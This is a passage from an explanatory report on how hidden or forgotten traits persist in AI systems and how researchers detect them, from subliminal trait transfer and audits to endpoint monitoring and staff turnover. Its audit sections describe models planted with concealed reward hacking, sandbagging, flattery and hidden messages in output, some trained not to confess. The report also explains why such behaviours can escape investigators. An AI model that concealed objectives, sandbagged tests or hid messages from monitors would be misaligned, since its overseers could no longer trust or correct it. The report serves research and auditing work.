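The French experiment gave the students more help than ordinary training would. They learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens, not just the tokens it produced, and the researchers kept only the half of the answers most characteristic of the teacher. Even so, the three students' rates ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%. A student trained only on the tokens the teacher produced needed a dataset 50 times as large, and its rate peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%.

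The researchers trained the letter-counting students on ordinary text, using the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions. Under a more common LoRA set-up, accuracy rose only to 44.1%, but a control student trained on the original model's answers stayed at 26.6%. A student from another model family, Nemotron, did not improve, although it learned to count letters when the researchers trained it directly on the task.

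Inheritance was incomplete in every case. The students in the French experiment kept about a quarter of their teachers' rate, and at the same proportional loss, it would fall below 2% after two more generations. Dubiński and colleagues did not train further generations, and they warn that their results do not establish how much inheritance matters in production. Companies' datasets are larger and more varied, and may contain open examples of the trait, which could make it pass on more strongly.

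A trait can also pass from one model to another through scores alone, which is a hidden version of what probably happened with OpenAI's goblins. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a student model wrote invented syllables or lists of numbers, and a judge model with a favourite animal scored them. The student never saw any text by the judge. The researchers trained the student on these scores with RL, then compared it with a student whose judge preferred a different animal.

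They tried 48 combinations of student, judge, animals and type of text, and discarded two because the students produced too little valid text. The judge's preference reached the student in 17 of the remaining 46. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%, and the students' answers mostly stayed the same. When the researchers removed only the part of the score that differed between the two judges, the effect disappeared. They also found that some less benign preferences, such as a judge's liking for rude or harsh replies, could show up in a student's answers.

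An investigator who knows the teacher's trait may still not know which traits to look for in the student. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often became more likely to express both the teacher's trait and related ones. For example, a student whose teacher preferred emerald might favour another shade of green.

### Narrow data with broad effects

Data can also have surprising effects when its content is visible. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on narrow tasks such as writing insecure code, and the models became broadly misaligned. Nief and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues then found the same effect across several model families, sizes and training methods. In later work by Betley and colleagues, models trained on old-fashioned names for birds sometimes answered as if it were an earlier century.

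A label such as "examples of insecure code" would accurately describe the first dataset, but a later engineer could not tell from it how the model would behave in conversations unrelated to code. The record would also need to include the results of training a model on the data.

Retraining does not necessarily remove what a model has learned in this way. Researchers have planted behaviours that appear only under certain conditions and found that the behaviours survived later safety training.

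### Recovering a trait from stored data

If a company kept the lists of numbers but forgot how the teacher was set up, reading the lists would not help much. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a biased teacher's lists from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Hu and colleagues developed a method, SALVE, that gets much more out of the same kind of data by using the original model as well. They look for the system prompt under which the original model would have been most likely to write those lists. If s* is the teacher's real prompt and s is a candidate, the average error in predicting the teacher's answers is:

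L(s) = H + KL(s* ‖ s)

H is the unavoidable error from randomness in the teacher's answers, and it is the same for every candidate. KL measures how much the predictions under s differ from those under s*. It is zero if the predictions are identical and positive otherwise, so no prompt can do better than the real one.

Nobody can try every possible prompt, so SALVE first finds a string of numbers that works well in place of a written system prompt. It then asks the model to put that string into words and builds the answer one sentence at a time, keeping the candidates that best predict the stored data.

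SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Hu and colleagues also tried eight existing methods, of which one succeeded in 7 runs and the others in none. For data from a cat-loving teacher, SALVE produced a prompt describing an assistant with "a profound love for cats". SALVE could also recover a preference from data that had not passed the preference on to the student, so a company could check old data before training a new model on it.

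The method needs both the data and the model that generated it, or at least the version of that model from before anyone altered it. A company that archives its datasets but deletes its old models could not use it. The traits in these tests were also easy to put into words. Hu and colleagues recovered the trait less reliably when the teacher had been biased with a steering vector instead of a prompt.

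Even complete training data may not be enough to explain a model's behaviour without a record of the training run. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) changed a model's favourite animal by training it on random numbers that no teacher model had written and leaving certain numbers out. The best numbers to leave out varied between models, and even between runs that differed only in their random settings or the order of the data. These preliminary results suggest that the same dataset can have different effects in two training runs.

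### Blind audits

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores by reward hacking and to conceal this objective, then asked four teams to investigate it in a blind audit. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the teams found the objective.

Four teams are too few to measure how much any particular record or tool helps, since three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 19% and 99%. In another blind audit, by Taylor and colleagues, investigators who could only talk to the models failed to identify those that were sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests).

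People cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One copy flattered users, for example, and another hid messages in its output when its task appeared to be writing training data for other models. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that showed it or on documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to admit to the behaviour, which gave 56 models.

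The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with its best tool. That tool used another model to write the openings of many different texts, and the model under investigation then continued them.

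Access to the model's internal activity helped less. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, five tools of this type raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three to four percentage points, partly because the agent followed false leads. A tool meant to make models more honest caused them to admit to faults they did not have, and the success rate with it was 22.3%.

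The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the model had learned the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents, and in 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned it from conversations. Traits that real models inherit through fine-tuning examples are probably more like those of the second group, except that nobody has trained the models to hide them.

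Some tools recovered traces of lost training data from the model itself. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The agent rarely discovered this through conversation. When it made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, as users in its training data had. With this tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

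Sheshadri and colleagues did not give the agent the training data, the change history or any notes. *AuditBench* therefore shows how far an investigator can get without records, but not how much records would have helped.

### Comparing two versions

Model diffing compares two models directly to look for changes that nobody thought to test for. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes comparing the models' internal activity to find features that only one of them has. Earlier studies mostly compared a model with a fine-tuned copy of itself. This paper extends the method to models with different architectures, which matters because a new release may not have the same architecture as the old one.

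Minder and colleagues let an AI agent compare a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues report that this agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning data significantly more accurately than agents that could only question the model. This is some of the most direct evidence that keeping an earlier model makes the cause of a change in behaviour easier to find.

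Two models can sometimes be compared without access to their internal activity. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe how two models' behaviour differed. This worked about as well as a method based on internal features, and it usually produced more general descriptions. A company that had kept only the old model's answers could therefore still compare releases by giving the new model the same prompts.

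If the tax firm compared its 2026 assistant with the 2025 one, model diffing would not reveal the effect of the 300-word penalty, because both versions had learned to keep their answers short. The firm would need to compare it with a model from before the spring of 2024. This is another reason to keep a fixed baseline, and a problem for any company whose oldest surviving model already has the fault.

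### How planted behaviours differ from real legacy faults

The researchers usually planted these behaviours through brief training on a single subject. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such training leaves unusually clear traces, which may make the behaviour easier to find than one that developed gradually from many sources. But they also trained their models not to confess, which made the search harder than for most legacy faults.

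The investigators also knew that there was something to find. *AuditBench* told its agent to look for a planted behaviour, and nine wrong guesses carried no penalty. At a company, each wrong guess might take an engineer several days, and there might be no fault at all. OpenAI's staff had already measured the goblin habit but were slow to recognise that it deserved an investigation. To test how well investigators judge whether a fault exists, an audit could include some unaltered models and count how often investigators report a fault in them.

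Training data and old weights also only partly replace documentation. They can show what a model learned and when it changed, but not why somebody chose a reward or whether another part of the system now depends on that reward. None of these studies varied whether investigators could ask the people who had planted the behaviour. Naur's account of the two compiler teams is closer to such a comparison, but it was not an experiment.

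Researchers could test whether lost knowledge makes a fault's cause harder to find by giving four groups of investigators the same model with a planted fault. One group would get only the model, the second would also get the developers' notes, the third would get an hour with the developers instead of the notes, and the fourth would get both. The researchers would measure how long each group takes to find the cause, and whether it can then remove the faulty component without breaking anything else.

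## Measurements of deployed models and public repositories

Since 2023, researchers have looked for changes in commercial models by comparing their answers on different dates. Some of these tests are now cheap enough to run every hour. Other researchers have searched public repositories for missing versions, withdrawn datasets and comments in which programmers admit to shortcuts. Together, they have found many changes and many gaps in the records, but have seldom found out why a model changed.

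### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These are some of their results for GPT-4:

| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Writing code that passes its tests exactly as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% |
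| The same code after removal of any extra text | 52.0% | 70.0% |
| Giving an opinion when a survey asks for one | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Answering questions that need several searches of Wikipedia | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Medical licensing exam | 86.6% | 82.4% |

The prompt for the coding task asked for code only. In June, GPT-4 put display formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running. Once the researchers removed the marks, the June version did better than the March version. With only 50 problems, that improvement has a standard score of about 1.85, just under the usual threshold of 1.96, so chance could explain it. The fall from 52% to 10% with the marks left in is too large for chance to explain. A company whose software ran GPT-4's code directly would have had a serious problem, even though the code itself was no worse.

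Format also affected the Wikipedia task, in the opposite direction. The program that ran the searches could only parse replies in a fixed format, and in March GPT-4 sometimes found the right answer but did not write it in that format.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) disputed the conclusion many readers drew from the paper, that GPT-4 had become less capable. They pointed out that the paper's first version had tested only prime numbers. When they tried 500 composite numbers, they found that the March model almost always guessed "prime" and the June model almost always guessed "composite". They argued that the model's behaviour had changed but that nobody had shown a loss of ability.

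Chen and his co-authors later added 500 composite numbers, and the gap between March and June remained. The two teams had chosen their composites differently, however. Narayanan and Kapoor used only numbers with no factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 67% of which are even or end in 5. A model that called every number prime unless its last digit ruled this out would therefore score:

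0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 67% ≈ 84%

Judging each number by its last digit alone gives the same score that GPT-4 got in March. The match may be a coincidence, but it means that the March model need not have done much more than check the last digit. A model that always answered "composite" would score 50%, which is close to the June result.

Even Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say whether the models were getting better or worse overall. The answer depends heavily on the choice of task. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT daily and monthly on 21 collections of standard language tasks, and Chen and his co-authors note that most of the shifts it reported on common benchmarks were below 5%.

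The 2023 study usefully measured how much answers vary between runs of the same model version. GPT-3.5's answers to 27% of the opinion survey questions changed between March and June, but when the researchers ran the same version twice, its answers differed on only 2.8% of questions in one case and 7.0% in the other. The study's main limitation is that OpenAI offered the two versions as separate snapshots, so it measured the effects of a known update and cannot show whether a model changes without notice.

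Known updates to newer models can also have mixed effects. *The Moving Target* (2026) made 40 comparisons between neighbouring generations of open chat models on trustworthiness benchmarks. Scores moved by an average of 8.0 percentage points, whereas a simple model of chance would produce about 2.2, and 47.5% of the changes were for the worse. The comparison with chance is rough, because the calculation ignores the fact that both generations answered the same questions.

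### Changes behind an unchanged name

Some model names, like the "Latest" setting in ChatGPT, refer to whichever model the provider currently serves under them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 through such a name twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A customer relying on the earlier result would have received no error message about the change.

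Other names contain a date, which suggests that the model behind them will stay the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment that used one such model, OpenAI's GPT-4o snapshot of 6 August 2024, as an evaluator and measured how strongly it influenced an AI agent's preferences. In May 2026 the measure averaged 1.176 over eight runs. A repeat in June with the same protocol and snapshot gave exactly zero in all eight runs.

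The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but OpenAI has not confirmed an update, and the eight zeros could also have come from a small change in the format of the replies that stopped the researchers' program from reading them. A small format change had a similar effect in tests of GPT-4's code in June 2023.

A provider can also change a model's behaviour without altering its weights. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a model that began to refuse two questions about veterinary matters during the study. One component of its bias towards "yes" or "no" halved while a related one did not change, so a single overall score might have hidden the shift. The model determines whether to reason before it answers, and in June it reasoned in 59% of runs. When the researchers later requested maximum effort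 to recover the earlier behaviour, it reasoned in every run but wrote only about 80% as much as before. The paper's lesson is that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior". Researchers should record the date of each test and repeat some standard questions as a small fixed baseline.

### How to test which model is answering

A customer cannot check a model by comparing two answers, because most models answer the same prompt differently each time. She has to compare how often different answers occur. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this for Meta's Llama models. Anyone can download these, and many companies run them for customers. The test has four steps:

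1. Collect about ten answers to each of 20 or 25 prompts from the company, and the same number from a trusted copy of the model.
2. Take two answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same character. Repeat this for many pairs.
3. Calculate the average count for two trusted answers (T), for two of the company's answers (C), and for one of each (M).
4. Calculate the distance D = T + C − 2M and work out how large it could be by chance, for example by shuffling the answers between the two groups many times.

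Suppose two trusted answers match at 300 positions on average, two of the company's answers match at 320, and a trusted answer and a company answer match at 290. Then D is 300 + 320 − (2 × 290) = 40. If the company were running the same model in the same way, all three averages would be about equal and D would be close to zero.

In simulations, the test typically caught about 77% of known alterations. Gao and her co-authors then tried it in the summer of 2024 on 31 endpoints, each an address where one provider offers one model. They found that 11 differed from Meta's weights, using a threshold that should give fewer than one false alarm among 31. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed the test. Its version of one small Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

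The test doesn't show what a company did. The company may have stored the weights with fewer digits to save money (quantization), added a hidden watermark, or made a mistake in the code that picks words. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the audited companies, and all of its endpoints passed. Gao and colleagues disclosed this connection and did not share their results with any of the companies before publication.

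*DiFR* (2025) describes a later method that needs only one answer per prompt from the company. The auditor generates about 100 answers with her own copy of the model and ranks the company's answer among them by probability. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The method requires a copy of the model, so a customer could not use it on GPT-6 or Claude.

### Watching endpoints for months

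*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper way to monitor a model. The program sends the letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. It then tracks the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which some providers return and which change slightly whenever the weights do. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Checking an endpoint every hour for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues.

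Monitoring of 189 endpoints from ten providers over more than four months found 37 suspected changes. The monitoring time for all endpoints adds up to 42.8 years, so an average endpoint had a little less than one suspected change a year. OpenAI and xAI, which run their own models, had one in 9.7 endpoint-years. The other providers had 36 in 33.1 endpoint-years, about ten times the rate, and nearly all of those affected models with public weights. Publishing a model's weights therefore doesn't ensure that the companies hosting it will keep its behaviour stable.

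One of the endpoints without a detected change was the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, which was monitored between June and December 2025. This shows that the snapshot could stay stable for months, but not whether OpenAI changed it in 2026.

The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius AI would not give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. The researchers had no other way to confirm the changes, so they reported only very large shifts, at least twelve standard deviations above an endpoint's usual level, and probably missed smaller ones.

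Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned token probabilities. They therefore developed a test for model changes that needs only the reply. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most probable. At temperature zero, the model sometimes outputs one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, after which the model always outputs the same token.

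The researchers asked each of five such prompts three times a day. If a tie is still intact, all three replies agree by chance a quarter of the time:

2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4

The chance of this happening with all five prompts on the same day is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand. The researchers also required a change to last at least four days. They watched 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight changes. Together AI's public changelog explained one of them. On 29 January the company had started sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral 3 14B, a different model twice the size. Developers who had read the changelog knew about this, but a program that still requested the old model would have received answers from the new one.

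Of the 45 suspected changes in these two studies, this is the only one that a public record directly explained. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) use a different method in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*. They send 800 short requests every few hours and compare the replies with an earlier set. In December 2025 their system flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched to another hardware supplier after a machine failed.

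Leshin and colleagues also compared companies that ran the same model, Kimi K2. In November 2025, DeepInfra's version changed in almost every test, while the version run by Moonshot AI, the model's developer, did not change. Three of the four researchers work for Project VAIL, which operates the monitoring service, so they have an interest in showing that customers need one. Their controlled tests support the method, though. It detected a new model, new serving software and quantization at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

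None of these methods can distinguish an old fault from new hardware. The compiler fault that Anthropic exposed when it removed its workaround might well have shown up as a change, but so would a routine replacement of chips. A monitor can show engineers when the behaviour changed, which narrows the search, but they still need the provider's records to find the cause.

### Resellers and research papers

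Some researchers reach commercial models through unofficial resellers, often because the developer does not sell to their country. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues call these services shadow APIs in *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026). They found 17 of them in the code of 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of the services, using prompts that different models answer in characteristic ways. Eleven endpoints failed this test, and three more differed substantially from the official versions. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through the official service but only about 37% through the resellers.

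These results make research papers less reliable as records of model behaviour. A paper that names Gemini 2.5 Flash may report the behaviour of some other model, and a later reader who gets different results could mistake the difference for drift. Zhang and colleagues caution that a match with another model is only probable, that it does not show the seller intended to deceive, and that their results do not cover the 14 services they did not test. Four of the 17 services have since closed, so nobody can repeat the experiments that relied on them.

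A customer can now run a similar check for less than five cents. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model 250 times to make simple choices, such as picking a number or a colour from a list. Models differ in which options they pick most often. When the researchers substituted one of 16 models for another, the test usually detected the switch. It could also raise an alarm when the reseller had kept the same model but changed its settings, for example by adding a system prompt. The researchers therefore describe it as a test of behaviour, not of weights.

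### Missing versions and withdrawn datasets

*Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) examined 52,227 language models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. About 41% of changes to weight files appeared neither in the model's version name nor in its documentation, even though the site's public files and saved history should make a model's lineage easier to trace.

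The study also found that 57% of major versions and 65% of minor versions were missing from their owners' repositories. A major version, such as 2.0, normally contains bigger changes than a minor one, such as 1.1. Anyone trying to find out when a behaviour entered a series of models may therefore be unable to test the version in which it first appeared. The study does not establish whether owners deleted the missing versions or never published them.

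Version numbers carried some information, since the odds that the weights had changed were about 2.2 times as high for a major version as for a minor one. The model card, the document that describes a model, was the part that changed most often, in 71% of major version updates and 80% of minor ones. These figures do not measure whether the updated cards were complete or explained the changes.

A dataset can remain in use after its creators withdraw it. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined nearly 1,000 papers that cite three collections of images of people. The creators of two of them, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, had withdrawn them after criticism, but researchers continued to use them, partly through altered copies made by others. A copy may have a new name and no mention of the withdrawal, which makes it an undocumented legacy component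 for anyone who trains a model on it. The study covers published research, so it does not measure how many commercial products depend on such data.

### Models that age and shortcuts that programmers admit

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, measured the effect of data drift. They trained four standard types of model on data from healthcare, transport, finance and weather, then tested the unchanged models on data from later and later dates. Accuracy declined over time in 91% of cases.

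These were small models that predict numbers, and the study came out before ChatGPT. The 91% figure is therefore not an estimate for chatbots, which are trained on much broader data and can often look up recent facts.

Programmers sometimes label their own shortcuts with comments such as "temporary fix, remove later". Researchers call these comments self-admitted technical debt and can search thousands of files for them. For *A Taxonomy of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Deep Learning Systems*, Pepe, Zampetti and colleagues (2024) collected such comments from 100 open-source Python projects and read a sample of 443. They sorted the shortcuts specific to deep learning into seven categories with 41 detailed types. The taxonomy shows that the shortcuts are varied, but not how often they cause faults.

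Ximenes, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Issues that Lead to Code Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, went through the stages of building a machine-learning system, listed 34 problems that might create debt in the code, and discussed the list with a focus group. Such a list can include problems that nobody mentions in a comment, but it depends on the opinions of a few people and doesn't measure how common each problem is.

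Searches for admitted debt miss the hardest cases, where nobody left a comment. Such a search would find the tax firm's line only because the engineer marked it "temporary", though the line would have done the same harm without the comment. A project with many such comments may even be in better condition than one with none, because its programmers have recorded which parts they do not trust.

Public projects may also be a poor guide to the code inside AI laboratories. Many are small or abandoned, and few contain anything like the reward code behind a commercial chatbot. A laboratory has more staff to review changes, which should reduce forgotten shortcuts. But it also has many teams working on the same system and may release new models only weeks apart, which leaves engineers less time to remove old shortcuts.

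## Staff turnover: what archives, interviews and inquiries show

A comment that says "temporary" shows that a programmer distrusted a line of code, but researchers need other evidence to tell whether anyone at the company still understands it. They estimate this from software archives, which record who changed each line and when. If everyone who worked on a file has left, they assume that much of the knowledge behind it is lost. Archives let researchers compare thousands of projects, but they record only what people typed. To learn what people knew, researchers can use interviews and official inquiries, which cover far fewer cases.

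### The truck factor

A project's truck factor is the smallest number of people whose departure would put the project in serious trouble. The name comes from the idea that a truck might hit them. People worried about this before the term existed. In 1994, a member of the Python mailing list asked what would happen if the language's creator, Guido van Rossum, suddenly died. The writer had just been to a meeting where the main objection to using Python was that it depended on van Rossum.

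Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, turned the idea into a calculation. They credit each file to one or more authors, remove the author with the most files, and repeat until fewer than half of the files have an author left. The number of people removed is the truck factor. For example, the tax firm's assistant might consist of five files:

| File | Author |
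|---|---|
| Reward code | Ana |
| Data filter | Ana |
| Serving code | Ana |
| System prompt | Ben |
| Safety filter | Chloe |

If Ana leaves, only two of the five files (40%) still have an author, which is less than half, so the truck factor is 1. If Ben were also an author of the serving code, three files (60%) would still have an author after Ana left. Ben would have to leave too before the share fell below half, so the truck factor would be 2.

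In both cases, nobody who wrote the reward code remains after Ana leaves. The truck factor measures the risk to a whole project, but a single forgotten file can cause trouble long before the whole project is at risk.

To decide who counts as an author, Avelino and colleagues used a formula from earlier research:

score = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise. DL is the number of changes the developer has made to it, and AC is the number made by other people. A developer counts as an author if their score is at least 3.293 and more than three quarters of the highest score for that file. If Ana created the serving code and has changed it ten times, Ben becomes its second author with his ninth change, when his score is 4.00 and hers is 5.29.

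The researchers examined 133 popular projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and found that 65% had a truck factor of 1 or 2. They then asked developers from 67 of the projects whether the results were right. In 84% of the valid answers, developers at least partly agreed with the list of main authors, but only 53% were positive or partly positive about the truck factor. The method seems better at identifying the main authors than at predicting how badly a project would suffer without them.

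The result also depends on which files the researchers count. Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Macs, had a truck factor of 250 when they included contributors' thousands of short installation recipes, and 2 when they left the recipes out. An AI laboratory could get a similarly misleading result if hundreds of people had each written a few training tasks but only two understood the scoring code.

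### Departures, defects and abandoned files

A low truck factor indicates only possible harm, but Mockus's *Organizational volatility and its effects on software defects* (2010) measured actual harm. It compared organisational changes with customer-reported defects in a large software project at Avaya, a telecommunications company. Quality was significantly lower close to an organisational change. Departures had a negative effect, but the arrival of new developers did not.

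This fits the idea that departing staff take knowledge with them, but other explanations are possible. *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects* (Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby, 2015) notes that Avaya was experimenting with outsourcing at the time and that layoffs were common. Layoffs can harm quality in other ways, such as by leaving fewer people to test the product.

Nassif and Robillard's *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects* cites some evidence that helps to separate these explanations. Foucault and colleagues found that external turnover lowered software quality, but found no statistically significant link between internal turnover and quality. This is what one would expect if lost knowledge matters, because people who move within a project can still answer questions about their old work. However, the lack of a statistically significant link doesn't prove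 that internal moves are harmless.

In 2016, Rigby and colleagues tried to measure the lost knowledge itself. They credited each line of code to the last person who had changed it and treated a file as abandoned once at least 90% of its lines were credited to people who had left. They counted the files that became abandoned each quarter in an Avaya product and in Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is based.

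In Chromium, the average was 194 files a quarter, but in the worst 5% of quarters it was 709. The second figure is called the expected shortfall, a measure that Rigby and colleagues took from finance, where it describes rare but heavy losses. Nassif and Robillard repeated the analysis on eight open-source projects, five of which are shown here:

| Project | Files abandoned in an average quarter | Average for the worst 5% of quarters | Ratio |
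|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab (code hosting) | 9 | 17 | 1.9 |
| Chromium (web browser) | 268 | 700 | 2.6 |
| Linux (operating system) | 297 | 1,218 | 4.1 |
| Kodi (media player) | 134 | 1,069 | 8.0 |
| Apereo CAS (login service) | 9 | 103 | 11.4 |

The figures for the worst quarters are rough. None of the five projects had more than 27 quarters of data, so the worst 5% is little more than one quarter, and the researchers estimated the rest by fitting a smooth curve. They found the same pattern when they counted in two-week periods, which gave more data. A team that can easily cope with its usual departures may therefore be unprepared for an exceptional one.

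Rigby and colleagues also simulated what would have happened if the same number of people had left each quarter but had been chosen at random. The simulated losses were usually larger than the real ones, probably because people who have contributed a lot are less likely to leave. Nassif and Robillard found the same in most of the projects they studied, but not in Linux. A count of departures alone may therefore exaggerate the loss.

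Many abandoned files stayed in use for years. In seven of the eight projects, at least a quarter of them went two years or more without anyone deleting them or taking them over, and in five projects more than half did. This is good evidence that software can contain old parts whose authors have gone. It doesn't show that those parts are faulty, since some files go untouched because they work.

### Projects that lose all their main developers

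In *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) examined 1,932 popular GitHub projects, 57% of which had only one main developer (a truck factor of 1). They found that 315 projects (16%) had lost all their main developers at some point. Of these, 128 (41%) recovered by attracting at least one new main developer, and a single newcomer was enough in 86% of the recoveries.

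The researchers also surveyed 33 developers who had taken over such projects. Most knew the project was at risk when they started contributing, and their main motive was that they used the software themselves. The main obstacles were lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the code. Lost knowledge was not among them, which is surprising if it makes old software as hard to maintain as Naur believed. But the survey covered only people who had succeeded, and those who had tried to understand an abandoned project and given up might have answered differently.

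"Recovered" also has a narrow meaning here. The formula counts a newcomer who makes enough changes as a main author, even if they don't understand the older code. They could have added features for years without opening the files that only the departed developers understood.

Some developers who seem to have left come back. Avelino and colleagues treated a developer as gone if their last change was at least a year older than the project's most recent one. When they tested this rule, they found that 18% of main developers had at some point taken a break of more than a year and then returned. *Myth* (2024), a paper on the loss of core developers, describes a study of 18 projects in which people who had abandoned a project had a 35% to 55% chance of returning. One reason to be careful about applying the results to AI companies is that a volunteer can return to an open-source project at any time,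 while an engineer who has joined a competitor usually can't look at the old code.

### Why authorship is an imperfect measure of knowledge

All these studies use authorship as a proxy for knowledge. In Never Work in Theory's *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss* (2021), a reviewer of Rigby's paper doubted that changes to files accurately show who knows what, but had no better measure.

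The measure can overstate or understate the loss of knowledge. Nassif and Robillard point out that people who review code or write documentation may know part of a project in detail without having changed much of it. If such a reviewer stays after the author leaves, the measure overstates the loss. It can understate the loss when someone reformats a file, because that person may become the last to have changed every line without having learned why any of them is there. The formula for authorship also has no term for time, so a developer can count as an author of a file they last opened ten years ago.

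A more serious problem for legacy components is that these methods work with whole files. The tax firm's penalty is one line in the reward file. If the file also has 999 lines by people who still work at the firm, only 0.1% of it is abandoned, far below the 90% threshold, and every method described here would classify the file as well understood.

Code archives also leave out much of what people know about a machine-learning system. They may show who wrote the program that filters the training data, but not who remembers why the team rejected one supplier's data or stopped trusting a certain grader.

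Interviews can cover knowledge that was never archived. For *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Practice*, Robillard (2021) interviewed 27 developers and managers at three companies about what happens when colleagues leave. He argued that the usual ways of limiting knowledge loss work only if a company adapts them to its own circumstances. Three companies are too few to show how often such losses occur, but the interviewees were professionals, and their work is closer to an AI laboratory's than work on a volunteer project is.

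### Data cascades

The best-known interviews about lost or missing knowledge in machine learning concern data. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021), which predates ChatGPT, reports interviews with 53 people in India, East and West Africa and the United States. They worked on AI in fields where mistakes can do serious harm, such as cancer detection and loan decisions.

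Google Research's *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* uses the term "data cascades" for problems with data that cause further problems later, and describes the result as technical debt that builds up. The paper puts the prevalence of data cascades at 92% and reports that they were often invisible at first and had delayed effects.

According to a summary by Deepgram, a company that sells speech recognition, the paper identified four triggers:

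- changes in the physical world, such as wind or rain moving an image sensor
- too little knowledge of the field in which the system will be used
- conflicting rewards for the people involved
- poor documentation between organisations

The last trigger can cause knowledge loss even if nobody resigns. For example, a hospital might label unclear scans with a 0 and pass them to a software company whose engineers assume that 0 means "healthy". The model would then learn to classify unclear scans as healthy. The hospital's staff would still know what the label means, but not that the engineers had misunderstood it, and the engineers would have no reason to ask.

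The 92% figure comes from practitioners' accounts of their own work, so it does not mean that 92% of AI systems are faulty. People in high-stakes fields may also have more trouble with data than others, since they often have to collect it in difficult conditions, or they may be more likely to notice problems.

Training data now includes material that no person wrote. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) uses the same kind of interview to study synthetic data, labels produced by models, and models' judgements of other models. It also cites audits that found it hard to establish licences for data at the scale that training requires. A licence is one of the simplest facts to record about a dataset, so companies that lose track of licences have probably also lost track of why they included the data.

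### How soon an author is likely to leave

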